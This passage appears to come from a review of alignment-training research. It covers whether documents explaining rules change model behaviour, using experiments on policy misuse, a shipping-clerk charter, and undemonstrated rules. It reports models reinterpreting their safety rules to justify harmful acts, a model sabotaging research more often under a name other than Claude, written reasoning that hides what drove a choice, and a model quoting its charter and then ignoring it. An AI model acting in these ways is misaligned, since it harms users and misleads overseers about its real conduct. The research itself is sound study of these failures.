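These results are more reliable than the ones about cheese. When Baines and colleagues tested the released models, they measured 3.3% for Qwen2.5 and 10.7% for Qwen3, and their own training runs gave similar figures. With the documents, Qwen2.5 also did about as well using one-fortieth of the demonstrations. However, Qwen3 also got close to zero without the documents when it was trained on enough demonstrations with written reasoning, so for that model the documents may have been a faster way to reach the same result.

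### Reasons against more rules

Explaining a rule makes a document longer, so Li and colleagues tested whether the extra length might be what helps. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third divided the rules into many detailed subrules and was as long as the second. They trained models on equal amounts of text about each spec.

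Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. The difference between them showed in what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act:

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

A model that has learned what the rules are for should find it harder to twist their wording than a model that has only the rules. The figures fit this account well, and because the second and third specs were equally long, they are the best evidence in these studies that reasons have an effect that extra description doesn't. But they cover only one kind of bad reasoning, and only in what the model wrote. Models' written reasoning can omit what actually influenced them, as it did in the experiment on rules and their purposes.

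### The shipping clerk

Baines and colleagues wanted to know how far this kind of training can be relied on. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can hire the cheapest crew, or it can follow a charter that spreads the work more evenly. Under the charter, which never mentions cost, the clerk first rules out crews that don't qualify, such as those with too little skill for the voyage. It then gives the job to the crew with the fewest voyages that year and breaks ties by further criteria, such as how long a crew has waited.

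The models read documents about charter-following clerks, profit-seeking clerks or unrelated subjects. They then had ordinary instruction tuning, followed by 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. The tests used cases where they pointed to different crews. In another version, the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with ones that went against the documents. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, after 190 million tokens of documents:

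| Documents | Choice | All demonstrations ambiguous | 2% favour the other aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Charter's crew | 90% | 13% |
| Unrelated | Charter's crew | 37% | 5% |
| Profit | Cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |
| Unrelated | Cheapest crew | 55% | 9% |

When the demonstrations were all ambiguous, the documents determined the models' preferences, much as they had with cheese. Adding a few contrary examples removed most of the documents' influence. Baines and colleagues write that this reversed the models' preferences in both directions, but in their full results the model trained on profit still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's, by 46% to 38%.

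The 2% figure makes the models look more easily swayed than they were, because the other 98% of the demonstrations gave no evidence about which aim was right. Every informative example contradicted the documents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the documents make the charter's aim a million times more probable than profit, and that each contrary example is twice as probable if the clerk's aim is profit. Twenty contrary examples would be enough to cancel the documents' effect, and the model saw 164. A new employee who read the company's charter and then watched colleagues ignore it whenever it cost money might well draw the same conclusion.

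That explanation is incomplete, however. In a further test, 10% of the demonstrations favoured the charter and another 10% favoured profit. If the simple explanation were enough, these would roughly cancel and the documents would determine the model's behaviour, but most of the documents' influence disappeared. The model may have learned that clerks sometimes favour the charter and sometimes favour profit.

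The documents gave more protection in the safety tests. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the good demonstrations with bad ones, the Qwen2.5 model given the documents made harmful choices in 31% of cases, compared with 65% for the model without them. The protection was far from complete, since the rate was 6% without any bad demonstrations. With 20% bad demonstrations, the rate for the model given the documents rose to 67%, which was close to its starting rate.

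The model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time had about the same knowledge of its rules. In conversation, their answers also favored rule-following over profit at similar rates. It would therefore be hard to detect the difference in their behavior by asking them about their principles.

### Rules that nobody demonstrated

In another experiment, the demonstrations clearly followed the charter, but only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew affected the choice. The other two rules appeared only in the documents. One bars crews that have already completed three voyages that week, and the other favours crews with more deferrals that quarter when crews tie on the earlier criteria.

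GLM-4.5-Air followed the two undemonstrated rules 53% of the time after reading about the charter, compared with 19% after unrelated documents. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly in both cases.

About half the documents contained worked examples in which a clerk applies a rule to particular crews. These differ from demonstrations only in format, so the researchers replaced the examples for the two missing rules with the same amount of general description. The benefit shrank again. The researchers report that it was "reduced by a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, but it is unclear whether these figures are the shares lost or the shares kept. GLM's gain of 34 points could have fallen to about 9 or to about 25.

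In a separate experiment that is easier to interpret, Baines and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on ambiguous demonstrations and measured how often it chose the charter's crew over the cheapest one. The rate was 22% after training on unrelated documents and 65% after training on the usual charter documents. When the charter documents included no worked examples of any rule, it was 37%, so roughly two-thirds of the gain depended on the examples. The remaining 15 points show that description has some effect by itself, but explanations alone would be a poor substitute for demonstrations.

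The stress test is a better test of learning rules than of learning reasons. A clerk who understood that the charter is meant to share out work could guess that a busy crew should wait its turn, but not that the limit is three voyages a week. The documents also don't explain the rules very well. One memo justifies the deferral rule by saying that deferrals reflect the "intermediate frictions" a crew has absorbed, which wouldn't help anyone decide an unfamiliar case. Li and colleagues' spec explained why its rules were worth following, which may be part of why it did better.

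The later training method mattered too. Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma 4 model with reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments instead of demonstrations. Without written reasoning, having read the charter made only an 8-point difference, and the models mostly chose the cheapest crew. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then hired the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Kutasov and colleagues' improvements did survive reinforcement learning, but their training rewarded the conduct that the documents recommended, whereas the rewards in Baines and colleagues' experiment fitted either aim.

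### Reasons, descriptions or a different character?

An explanation in the training data might help for reasons that have little to do with explaining. It also describes the desired behaviour in more detail, and it portrays the sort of character who would think that way. These possibilities lead to different predictions:

| What the text supplies | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Reasons | The model handles cases that no document describes, and relaxes a rule where its reason doesn't apply |
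| More description | The model improves mainly in cases like those described, and extra detail helps as much as an explanation |
| A character | The model improves broadly, even on unrelated matters, provided it identifies with the character |

The worked examples in the shipping documents give some support to the explanation based on description. So does the finding that subrules helped Li and colleagues' models, though they helped less against policy misuse than reasons did. Description could also explain the cheese experiment. Documents saying that an assistant values affordable things describe its preferences in general terms, and a model could apply that description to art without treating affordability as a reason for anything.

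Much of Anthropic's evidence suggests that the training changes the model's character. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If the model were acting on reasons alone, the name should make no difference, because sabotaging research is equally wrong under any name. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on how AIs behave in the fiction it was trained on. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, so they hadn't fully adopted the character described in their training text.

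The stories fit this account as well. Many were just about awkward conversations with users, and they emphasised calm and healthy boundaries. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut harmful choices by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. To find out what the reasons contributed, they would have to compare the stories with versions in which the AI does the same things but the narrator doesn't explain why.

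OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports results that fit neither account well. It used documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had found that smaller models behaved worse after training on text about badly behaved AIs. Each document described an AI choosing a good or a bad action and explained why the AI avoided the alternative. OpenAI trained one model, similar in size to its o4-mini, on 230,000 documents about good choices, and another on the same number about bad ones. It then trained both models, and a third that was not trained on either set, on mathematics, programming and other reasoning.

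The models ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the training documents. In more realistic conversations, the two models trained on documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third model. On one benchmark, the model trained on documents about bad choices behaved better than the one trained on documents about good choices. The three models were indistinguishable on average on tasks with tools.

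If models adopted the reasons or characters they read about, the bad documents should have done harm. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents simply made good and bad conduct more salient to the model. However, its experiment left out safety training, and Li and colleagues found that documents work much better when suitable demonstrations follow. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how weak the documents can be alone than of what they add to full training.

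Models can also improve broadly without being taught reasons. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and report gains on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. Kutasov and colleagues got a small improvement by adding tool definitions and more varied instructions to their existing safety exercises, even though the tools were of no use in them. As with the CoinRun agent, variety helped without anyone explaining the right aim.

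These accounts can also be true together, since a character may be someone who acts for certain reasons. The reasons account differs most clearly from the others in predicting that a model will relax a rule when the reason for it no longer applies, as a sensible host would let a guest keep brand-new shoes on. None of the results above tests this prediction. The safety experiments measure whether a model keeps to its principles under temptation, which a rigid rule-follower would also do.

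### Trying it on an ordinary skill

None of these studies taught a model why people want translations. Programming was the closest any of them came to an ordinary skill. Baines and colleagues invented "Python 4", a version of Python in which, for example, every line ends in two semicolons and large numbers need underscores. They trained models on documents about eight such rules, then on programs that used only four of them.

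Training on the demonstrations made models use the other four rules less often. GLM-4.5-Air used them in 74.6% of suitable test problems before training on any demonstrations, and in 49.6% after training on about a thousand. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, the rate fell from 47.7% to 9.2%. The models had learned these rules from the documents, and then apparently learned from the demonstrations that programmers don't use them.

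Most of the rules are deliberately arbitrary, so they had little purpose that could be taught. When a larger problem called for one of the missing features, such as a symbol for multiplying tables of numbers, the models that solved the problem nearly always did so without using the feature. Their programs broke no rules and did what the user wanted, but they aren't evidence that the models had learned the feature. *R^3* (2026) reports that robots trained to reason in words coped better with new tasks than robots trained only to imitate, but the robots' reasoning was about how to do a task, not why anyone wanted it done.

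The cheese experiment would be easy to adapt to translation. One model would first be trained on documents about translators who work for travellers, and another on documents about translators who help students see how German sentences are built. Both would then be trained on translations that suit either purpose, such as "The train is full" for "Der Zug ist voll". The test sentence would be "Der Zug nach Ulm fährt heute nicht", which the first model should translate into natural English and the second into English that keeps the German word order.

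To separate the effect of reasons from that of description, the documents would have to leave out sample translations and any mention of word order. A third model could read only a rule, such as "write natural English", without being told who the translation is for. It should do as well as the first model on the example about the train to Ulm. It would have less information to guide its translation of "SEV ab Bahnhofsvorplatz", where travellers need to know about the replacement buses.
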